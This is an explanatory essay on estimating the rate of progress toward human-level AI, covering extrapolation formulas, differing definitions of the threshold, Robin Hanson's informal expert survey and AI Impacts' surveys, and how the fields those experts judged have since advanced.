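# Estimating long-run rates of progress toward human-level AI, and checking the estimates

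## What an estimate of the rate of progress consists of

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. One way to forecast when such a system will exist is to measure how far AI has come, how fast it has moved and how far it has to go, much as a driver works out an arrival time from distance and speed. Forecasters can do this without a theory of how engineers will build the system, but they have to choose a quantity to measure and an endpoint, and they differ on both.

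Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from a few years to centuries. The economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson put it at least a century away, perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

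### Four parts and a formula

An estimate of progress toward human-level AI needs a yardstick, a quantity that measures progress. The yardstick can be test scores, computing power, the length of task a system can finish, or an expert's feeling for how much of the problem the field has solved. The forecaster then needs the present level on that yardstick, the rate at which the level rises, and a threshold, the value the forecaster takes to mean human level.

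*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures the share of text-based work tasks that language models complete at a minimally sufficient quality, as judged by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about eight percentage points a year or a little more. If recent trends persist, the paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. Whether 97% would count as human level is a separate judgment, since the measure covers only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, and work of minimally sufficient quality may fall well short of what a good employee produces.

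With the four parts in hand, the basic formula is a division:

years left = (threshold − present level) ÷ yearly rate

On a hypothetical test with no maximum score, a system scored 10 last year and 20 this year, and skilled people score 160. The remaining distance is 140 points and the rate is 10 points a year, so the system would reach human level in 14 years if that rate held.

But a rise from 10 to 20 is also a doubling. If the score goes on doubling every year, it passes 40 and 80 and reaches 160 in three years. For growth of this kind the formula becomes

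years left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

which here is 1 × log₂(8) = 3. Or the gains may shrink. If each year's gain is 95% of the one before, the system needs about 26 years. If each is 90% of the one before, all the gains still to come (9 points, then 8.1, then 7.29 and so on) add up to only 90 points, the score levels off at 110, and the system never gets there.

| How the score grows | Years until 160 | Years until 320 |
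|---|---|---|
| 10 points every year | 14 | 30 |
| Doubles every year | 3 | 4 |
| Each gain is 95% of the last | about 26 | never (levels off at 210) |
| Each gain is 90% of the last | never (levels off at 110) | never |

The two observed scores fit every row, so they don't favour three years over fourteen. The forecaster has to get the shape of the curve from a longer record or from an argument about what drives the growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that in real forecasts, too, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift the predicted date.

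The last column doubles the threshold from 160 to 320, to represent a stricter definition of human level. This delays the forecast date by sixteen years on the straight line, but by only one year on the exponential. The exact definition of human level therefore matters much less to someone who expects steady doubling than to someone who expects steady or slowing gains.

The yardstick also limits which curves are possible. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, but a straight line through the figures from Mertens and colleagues would cross 100% around the middle of 2029, so any sensible projection has to flatten, as theirs does. An exponential on one yardstick can also give a later date than a straight line on another. Lifland and colleagues drew a straight line through their estimates of AI systems' "research taste" (roughly, skill at choosing which experiments to run), which projected an AI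 that outperforms human AI researchers by the end of 2027. An exponential through workers' own reports of how much AI boosts their output gave mid-2028.

When the yardstick is an expert's judgement of the fraction covered, the whole distance is 1 and the formula takes the form that AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*:

years left = (years elapsed ÷ fraction covered) − years elapsed

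A field that covered 10% of the distance in twenty years would need 200 years in all, with 180 of them still to go.

### Where human level begins

People who publish dates for human-level AI, or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common name for roughly the same idea, rarely mean the same threshold. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers to two questions that sound nearly alike.

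One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about the full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were asked to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI, based on 1,714 respondents, and in 2116 for full automation, based on 774.

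That is a gap of 69 years, yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The gap is only ten years for a 10% chance, which the forecasts put at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. The gap at 50% persisted when AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new 50% years as 2042 and 2098. In both rounds, full automation was about four times as many years from the survey date as HLMI.

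Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And people who answered the full-automation question had just forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job first may well push the date for all jobs later. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) adds that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite being told not to.

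That last mistake comes easily. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe the full-automation date as one that requires economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out. (Language models drafted most of that report under human review, so this is weak evidence about how the survey's respondents read the question.)

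Some of the 69-year gap probably doesn't reflect beliefs about jobs. Even with the HLMI definition held fixed, the form of the question doubled the answer. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while answers from those who gave probabilities for set years implied 34. The survey team gets a single headline date by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, observes that both steps involve judgement calls. The safer reading is that researchers have no firm date in mind for either event, and that small cues in the wording change their answers a lot. The gap should not be taken as a considered view that human jobs will outlast human tasks by two generations.

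Thresholds vary even more outside the survey. Sarma and colleagues describe eight common definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The abbreviation HLMI also has two meanings. In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it required a machine to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, a far lower bar than beating everyone at everything. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% answered that it already exists. The poll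 was small, but those respondents have no remaining distance over which to estimate a rate.

Another source of confusion is the difference between a system existing and people using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. *My AI Opinions* forecasts the delay separately, giving an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

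Forecasters can agree on a definition and still disagree about when it will be met. Lifland and colleagues and Mowshowitz have both recently discussed when AI will be able to take over AI research from people, in light of the same new evidence. Lifland and colleagues think this will probably happen in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

### The outside view

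In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson took the guess that AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years and concluded that at least a century remained at current rates. He called this an "outside view calculation". An outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases or from past rates, made without a model of how anyone will build the technology. An inside view starts from such a model, which covers the obstacles that remain, who will work on them, and how long each should take.

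The outside view is attractive because a past rate already reflects the dead ends, funding droughts and unforeseen difficulties that a step-by-step plan tends to leave out. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on which past record the forecaster chooses. Sarma and colleagues mention that productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both are outside views of how technologies spread, but the first suggests a long wait before AI changes the economy and the second suggests a short one. Rates present the same problem. A forecaster can average progress over the last twenty years or the last two, and if progress has sped up, the two averages give very different dates.

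A past rate also doesn't reflect causes that have only just begun to operate. The main candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. An inside view can include this feedback, but only by assuming how strong it will be. Including it made a difference of months in the calculations by Lifland and colleagues. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for AI that outperforms human researchers, while their full model, which includes the feedback, gave a median of February 2027 once they had fitted it to the latest estimate of the pace. In an estimate that starts from a slower past rate, as Hanson's did, leaving out the feedback could change the date by decades or more.

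### Testing a rate before a date

A forecast of the rate of progress includes how far the chosen measure will move by next year, so anyone can check it then, whereas nobody can check a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047 for a long time.

In August 2026, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI accounted for a factor of 1.7 of this speedup, and they began to look for what was wrong with their model. They reached no firm conclusion about the cause, but they had discovered the error less than three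 months after making the forecast.

Such a check is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and if the figure were close to 1.3, the August forecast would look far less inaccurate. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range either, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

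Forecasters can also estimate rates directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024, a tripling of the pace. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. Given an agreed measure of progress, these forecasts can be scored long before any forecast for the 2040s.

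How much we can learn from a short wait depends on which curves are in dispute. In the invented example, next year's score will be 30 if growth is linear and 40 if it is exponential, so one more test will distinguish them. If growth is slowing, the score will be 29.5 or 29, which could easily be mistaken for 30 on a noisy test, even though the linear path reaches human level in 14 years and one of the slowing paths never does. No score next year can show that 160 was the right threshold for human level.

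## Asking researchers how much of the distance has been covered

Expert judgement is the easiest measure of progress to collect, because it requires no tests or historical records, only people who remember what their field used to be like. Hanson, who had worked in AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, went back to an AI conference in 2012 and compared the field with the one he had known. He was most impressed by a program that described simple videos in words. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences as true of the video and 8% as describing a salient event in it. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, with a long way still to go.

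### Hanson's question and the answers

Hanson asked himself and others who had spent about twenty years in a field how much of the distance from where the field stood twenty years ago to human-level abilities it had covered, and whether progress had noticeably sped up. His own answer for the parts of AI that deal with probability was 5% to 10%, the figure from which he calculated his century, and he saw no acceleration. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because a landmark book by Judea Pearl had appeared early in that period, in 1988.

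He kept asking people he met at conferences and workshops until 2017. During that time he clarified that he meant each field as people conceived of it twenty years earlier. Otherwise a researcher could define the field in hindsight as the problems on which AI did well, and report rapid progress by leaving out the problems that people had hoped to solve but hadn't.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers, and the table below adds details from Hanson's notes. A dash means he listed no answer about the pace.

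| Year | Who answered | Field | Covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
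| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
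| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

Most answers fall between 5% and 10%, but there are large exceptions. Robotic grasping had barely started to approach human ability. Both people who judged constraint satisfaction (problems such as timetabling, where a solution has to meet many conditions at once) said it had reached or passed human ability twenty years earlier.

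Of the nine answers about the pace, three were "steady", four "faster" and two "slower". (The summary on the AI Impacts page still mentions only one report of acceleration, which was true before the later answers came in.) Up to early 2015, Dollar was the only one of six people to report acceleration. From July 2015, all three people with a view on the pace did, and they all dated it to the previous few years.

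### From a fraction to a date

For a field that covered a fraction f of the distance in n years and keeps the same speed, the formula from the previous section becomes

years left = n/f − n = n × (1/f − 1)

An answer of 10% in twenty years leaves 180 years, as before, and 5% leaves 20 × 19 = 380 years. Cardie's 20% leaves 80 years, and Husfeldt's answer leaves more than 3,980. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson used a figure of 200 to 400 years for half of AI's subfields to reach human level. This range is n/f, so it includes the twenty years that have already passed. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

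All of this depends on constant speed. If the speed instead doubles every decade, and already did so during the twenty years in which the field covered its first 10%, then the field covered 3.3% in the first decade and 6.7% in the second. It would cover 13.3% in the next decade and 26.7% in the one after that.

| | Total covered at constant speed | Total covered if speed doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
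| Ten years ago | 5% | 3.3% |
| Now | 10% | 10% |
| In 10 years | 15% | 23.3% |
| In 20 years | 20% | 50% |
| In 30 years | 25% | past 100% |

The field arrives after about 29 and a half years, where the constant-speed formula gave 180. More generally, if the speed doubles every d years, the distance covered after t years is proportional to 2^(t/d) − 1, and solving for the moment when it reaches the whole distance gives

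years left = d × log₂(1 + (2^(n/d) − 1)/f) − n

With steady acceleration, n = 20 and d = 10, an answer of 5% implies about 39 more years and an answer of 1% about 62. At constant speed, the same answers imply 380 and 1,980 years. Acceleration therefore makes the estimate much less sensitive to whether the expert says 1% or 10%, but it also makes the estimate depend on the doubling time. An answer of 10% implies about 30 more years if the speed doubles every ten years, and about 49 if it doubles every twenty.

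The acceleration could also start now. If the speed was constant for the last twenty years, as Hanson's first respondents thought, and doubles every decade from now on, the remaining 90% takes about 37 and a half years. Deceleration has just as large an effect in the other direction. Rossi reported 10% with a slowdown, and if that meant a speed that halves every decade, her field would level off at about 13% of the distance to human-level AI.

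Hanson's respondents told him whether progress had sped up or slowed down, but not by how much. An answer of "no noticeable acceleration" also may not rule out much. Someone who can only place the total between 5% and 10% may not be able to tell a split of 5 and 5 percentage points from one of 3.3 and 6.7, even though the two splits give forecasts 150 years apart.

### Distance without a unit

Researchers also have to decide what a tenth of the way means, because Hanson's question didn't specify. Two researchers who agree on every fact about a system could therefore give different answers. In the invented test from the previous section, a system rose from 10 to 20 in a year and human level was 160. Measured in points, it has covered 10 of the 150 between its starting score and human level, or about 7%, and the formula gives 14 years left. Measured in doublings, it has covered one of four,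 or 25%, and the formula gives three years left.

So a forecaster cannot simply correct a fraction-covered estimate for acceleration. The correction may be right if the expert was thinking in points, but if the expert was thinking in doublings, the estimate already includes the growth and the correction counts it twice.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig gave Hanson an answer in 2014 that doesn't fit the scale. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and added that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that deeper question answering had far to go, and that search engines far surpassed people at recalling relevant pages. Usability is a sensible way to judge a technology, but it is a threshold, so reaching it doesn't show what share of the distance has been covered. And because some parts of a field are beyond human level while others are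 nowhere near it, any single percentage depends on how the expert weights the parts.

### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts put a version of the question to a larger group in 2016, in its first survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that 352 people responded, 21% of the researchers contacted, all of whom had papers at one of two leading conferences. The team asked only some of them the fraction question. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team included it as an outside view to compare with the dates people gave directly, knowing that Hanson's approach had produced much later dates.

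The wording, which survives in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, is more careful than Hanson's. Respondents first named the AI research area in which they had worked longest, and said for how long. They then considered three levels of progress in it:

- A: the state of the area when they entered it
- B: its present state
- C: the state at which software would have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area"

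The researchers said what fraction of the distance from A to C their area had covered so far, and whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it.

This fixes the starting point for each person, but it drops Hanson's condition that respondents consider the field as people once conceived of it. Respondents could name "deep learning" as their area, and many named it or machine learning as a whole. Deep learning was a popular answer in 2016 partly because it had been working so well, which is the kind of selection Hanson wanted to avoid.

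Of the 111 people who answered, AI Impacts excluded those who put their area at 100% or more and used the remaining 107. It applied the constant-speed formula to each answer and subtracted four years to count from 2020. For example, a researcher with six years in an area who thought it had come 13% of the way would have about 40 years left in 2016 and 36 in 2020. AI Impacts then took the median, and did the same for Hanson's respondents.

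| Group | People | Median years left, from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's informal survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

Hanson's estimate of 372 years from 2020 corresponds to an answer of 5% in 2012. At 5% per twenty years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020. An answer of 10% would have given 172 years. Several of his fifteen or so respondents gave each figure, so the estimate could differ by 200 years depending on which respondent happened to be the median.

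The 36 years match the survey's direct forecast exactly, but this is only weak confirmation of the outside view, because the survey's answers conflict and concern a different threshold. When asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing, the median respondent said 40 years from 2016. Respondents who were asked about particular occupations before full automation gave a median of 90 years, and those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%, not 50%. Level C also requires only rough parity at the tasks of one research area, while HLMI covers every task.

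The 2016 respondents agreed far more about the pace of progress than Hanson's did. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that 67% saw faster progress in the second half of their careers, and 10% in the first half. But the median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing three years with the three before, and as in Hanson's survey, nobody said how much faster progress had been. If the acceleration continued, the true dates would be earlier than those in the table, but we can't tell from the answers how much earlier.

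Later rounds have added little. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the questions, but the write-up includes no new extrapolation from the fraction of the distance covered. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues again found that most respondents had seen progress speed up in their area, where the median respondent had worked for five years.

The survey also collected other evidence about constant speed. It told some respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made had the cost fallen only by a factor of 5. The median answer was 50% less. If that is roughly right, the past speed depended on hardware getting cheaper that quickly, and extending the speed for 372 years means extending the hardware trend too. A 20-fold fall every decade for 372 years would multiply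 the computing power that a given sum can buy by about 10^48, which no engineer expects. Either hardware stops getting cheaper so quickly and progress slows, or AI reaches human level on a tiny fraction of that computing power, in which case the share covered must rise much faster in future than it has so far. Respondents thought ideas mattered as well as hardware, and also gave 50% for a halving of progress in algorithms. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because steady progress in the past still came from rapidly growing inputs.

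### Which field has to arrive

To turn estimates for individual subfields into a date for human-level AI, AI Impacts also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It acknowledges that this may be wrong. Reaching human level in a few subfields might be enough for people to call the result human-level AI, or an important subfield may not exist yet.

The estimate from Hanson's table depends mostly on the choice of field. If human-level AI required only language, Cardie's answer would put it 80 years away. If it required every field, Husfeldt's answer for explanation would put it almost four thousand years away. Hanson asked researchers he happened to meet, so the median of his list is not the median for AI as a whole. The 2016 sample was more systematic and covered 42 areas, but it included only machine-learning researchers and missed areas such as analogical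 reasoning and knowledge representation, for which Hanson had answers of 5% and 10%.

In 2016, answers from people who named machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years from 2020, while answers from people who named a narrow area such as robotics implied 44. One would expect the reverse, since human-level machine learning in general should include each of its parts. The published group sizes, 69 and 70, add up to more than the 107 answers, so the split may contain an error. If the difference is real, people may judge a broad field by its successes and a narrow one by its unsolved problems.

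### Does experience make for better answers?

When AI Impacts showed Hanson the gap between 36 years and 372, he replied by email in February 2020 that he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in a field, and asked the team to try the same. When it did, the median rose to 142 years. Experience seems to explain a good part of the gap, but that median comes from only eight people, so one or two different answers could move it by decades.

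In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson explained why he trusts veterans. He said that newcomers see AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and conclude that human-level AI is close, whereas someone who has worked on many problems can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most. He also drew on a psychological theory that people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something abstractly and from a distance. Asking researchers about AI in general encourages this kind of thinking, while asking about the problems they have worked on for twenty years reminds them of everything that still doesn't work.

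In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls that in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about impressive AI demonstrations and left for Silicon Valley, believing human-level AI was near.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most progress may have been recent, so that veterans average in slow early years that newcomers never saw, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The medians suggest a third explanation, that researchers give about the same answer however long they have been in the field. If everyone answered 15%, a researcher with five years' experience would have 24 years left from 2020, one with fifteen years would have 81, and one with twenty-five would have 138. The reported medians are 24, 86 and 142. This is a reconstruction, not a published breakdown of the answers, but if it is close, much of the experience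 effect arises because the formula multiplies by n, which gives people with a larger n a later date.

People who have watched the same field for different lengths of time could not all answer 15% if they agreed about its state. Suppose a field has moved at constant speed and has covered 15% of the distance from where it stood five years ago to human-level performance. Someone who has watched it for twenty-five years, and measures from where it stood then, should answer 47%. If the speed had doubled every decade, that person should still answer about a third. A five-year observer and a twenty-five-year observer could both answer 15% only if almost all the progress came in the last five years, or if they had different fields or endpoints in mind.

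The direct forecasts are consistent with this. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that seniority, measured from the start of a person's doctorate, did not predict when respondents expected HLMI. If long experience revealed how much work remained, one would expect veterans to give later dates. Hanson would answer that the direct question is too abstract for anyone to answer well. That is a fair reason to ask about concrete fields, but it doesn't explain how a veteran turns a long list of unsolved problems into a percentage.

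Hanson has since used a different measure, the small share of the world's income that goes to AI, to argue that human-level AI will arrive around 2150, and he thinks brain emulation is somewhat more likely to get there first. In the 2019 interview he also said that past experience, which the survey method relies on, is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar. His last few respondents give some reason to doubt that this condition held. Kelley, Kautz and Legault all said progress had sped up in the years just before he asked them, and if they were right, the twenty-year average was going out of date while Hanson was still collecting answers.

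## What later happened in the fields those researchers judged

The answers on Hanson's list imply where each field should stand in 2026 if it kept the same speed. The calculation scales each fraction f by the years that have passed since the researcher gave it:

fraction covered in 2026 = f × (20 + years since the answer) ÷ 20

Hanson's own estimate of 5% to 10% covered the twenty years before 2012, and thirty-four years have now passed since the start of that period. At a constant rate, multiplying by 34/20 gives 8.5% to 17%. Cardie's 20% for language dates from 2013, so it becomes 20% × 33/20 = 33%. The last column of the table instead assumes that the speed of progress doubles every decade, including during the twenty years the researcher looked back on.

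| Field | Answer | 2026 at constant speed | 2026 if speed doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI (Hanson, 2012) | 5–10% | 8.5–17% | 16–32% |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% | 16% |
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% | 59% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | Under 2.7% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Robotics (Legault, 2016) | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
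| Explanations people can understand (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.7% | Under 1.1% |

No test measures progress as a percentage of the distance to human level, but the assumption of constant speed can be checked without those percentages. If a field judged in 2012 has moved at a constant speed, it should have moved 70% as far in the fourteen years since then as in the twenty years before, whether it had covered 5% of the distance or 10%. If its speed doubled every decade, it should have moved about 2.2 times as far. Comparing the two periods still takes judgement, but it doesn't require knowing how far away human level is.

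### Language and translation

Norvig answered in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had become usable, while deeper question answering had far to go. This is a fair summary of the progress in language during the earlier period. At a constant rate, the thirteen years after Cardie's answer should have produced roughly two thirds as much progress as that earlier period.

AI systems can now answer questions on almost any subject. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and debated Hanson in 2024, points out in *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that language models can handle arbitrary queries in English and connect topics from different domains, with a primitive form of reasoning. The economist Luis Garicano says in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that translation seems like a solved problem. In the best comparison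 with human work, by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers found models' output good enough on most text tasks that take about an hour and a half.

If language processing had covered only 33% of the distance to human level since 1993, the gap between today's models and people would be twice as wide as the gap between the systems of 1993 and today's models, which is hard to believe. Someone could defend that figure only by giving enormous weight to the things models still do badly. Hanson's rule against redefining a field in hindsight makes this harder, because it excludes problems that nobody in 1993 counted as part of language processing.

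Models still have real weaknesses. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was 80% reliable only on tasks that would take a person 26 minutes or less, far shorter than the tasks it could do with 50% reliability. The essay also warns that models do much better on well-specified tasks whose success is easy to measure than on real work, where the goal, the context and the standard of success are messier.

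Garicano adds that world labour statistics show no drop in the amount of translation work. This could be because the machines fall short, but it could equally be because cheaper translation creates more demand, or because clients want a person to check and take responsibility for the text. Employment figures can't distinguish these explanations, but a blind comparison of human and machine translations could, if it used the contracts, manuals and novels that people pay to have translated.

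### Describing video and giving explanations

The video program that impressed Hanson in 2012 scored about 27% for truth and 8% for salience. Even if every salient sentence was also true, only about 30% of the true sentences would have mentioned something important in the video.

Those figures don't include a score for sentences written by people. Human writers would presumably score very well on truth but less well on salience, since viewers disagree about what matters in a scene. Today's general-purpose models describe much more varied footage than the 2012 program could, and they write much better prose, so progress has not been slow. To measure how much of the gap with people they have closed, someone would have to show judges the old clips with sentences by the old program, a current model and a person, without saying which was which. A tie between model and person would establish human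 level for one-sentence descriptions of simple clips. Other tests would be needed for harder tasks, such as following the plot of a film or noticing that a character is lying.

Husfeldt's answer of under 0.5% for explanation is harder to check, because "explanation" could mean two different abilities. If he meant explaining a subject to a person, chatbots do this well enough that a figure below 1% in 2026 looks far too low. If he meant programs that explain their own decisions, a low figure is easier to defend. A language model readily gives clear reasons for an answer, but those reasons may not describe the computation that produced it, and a reader can't tell whether they do from how sensible they sound. Hanson's one-sentence record of Husfeldt's view doesn't settle which ability he meant.

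### Abstract puzzles

Analogical reasoning, Melanie Mitchell's field, is the ability to see that two situations share a structure and to carry a conclusion from one to the other. The ARC-AGI tests come close to measuring it. François Chollet designed the first version, in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by an unstated rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses interactive environments instead, and the solver has to discover how each one works.

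Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version of the ARC-AGI test. In the ARC Prize Foundation's original *ARC-AGI-3* paper (2026), a preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on the new test, the highest of any leading model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. People can solve all of the new test's environments, but we can't infer from this how well one typical person would do on the whole set.

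The September figure depends on the test conditions. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, software that connects every company's models to the test in the same way. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher one is arguably fairer for judging whether an AI system can do what people do here, since people also use whatever memory they have. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

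The rise in scores from under 1% to over 60% in six months can't be compared directly with the prediction of 8.5%, because the two percentages measure different things. People who design a new test look for tasks that current systems fail, so scores start near zero however far the field has come. Gemini's scores of 98% and 0.37% show that it would be misleading to read a score as a fraction of the distance to human-level reasoning. The puzzles also have definite solutions, unlike many ordinary analogies, such as a lawyer's judgment that an old case resembles a new one.

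Still, for Mitchell's field to be at 8.5%, the distance left would have to be almost eleven times what it has covered since 1992. Chollet has moved away from that sort of view. He was known for deflating optimistic predictions, but *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports that he said his timelines had become shorter because researchers had made big progress on what he saw as the major obstacles.

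### Robotic hands

Progress in robotics has been much less dramatic. In the year after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* noted that AI had started writing high school essays while laundry folding remained unsolved. Cloth is a good test of Dollar's field, robotic grasping, because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Robot makers have since released videos of machines folding clothes, but a video of a success doesn't show how often the machine fails, how long it takes, or how it handles an unfamiliar garment. A fair comparison would put the robot and a person in an unfamiliar home and count the items each finished, their mistakes and anything they broke.

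Self-driving cars have done better. Shapira cites Waymo's cars around San Francisco, which he recalls being something like ten times safer than a human driver. That is a striking result for robotics, but it is little evidence of progress in grasping, because driving requires avoiding contact with objects.

Slow progress in robotic grasping fits constant speed, but it isn't much evidence against acceleration, because a field that starts below 1% looks much the same on either assumption. Dollar's answer implies at most 1.6% in 2026 at constant speed and 2.7% if speed doubles every decade, a difference too small to see in a robot's performance. On the accelerating path, a field at 1% in 2014 wouldn't pass 10% until the 2040s. Dollar himself said he had noticed some acceleration.

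The effect of a lag in robotics also depends on how human-level AI is defined. If it means doing nearly all intellectual work, grasping could stay near 2% without delaying it. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, so a lag in robotics could determine when it is reached.

### Whether this boom is like the earlier ones

An argument of Hanson's suggests that recent progress in language is less of a break than it seems. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he listed booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, besides the one then under way, and said that in each of them people mainly pointed to impressive demonstrations. In the 1960s, they thought a machine that could play chess could surely do anything. He asked whether anyone had evidence that the current boom was different, and thought people should answer this by comparing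 the size of the new achievements with the size of the old ones.

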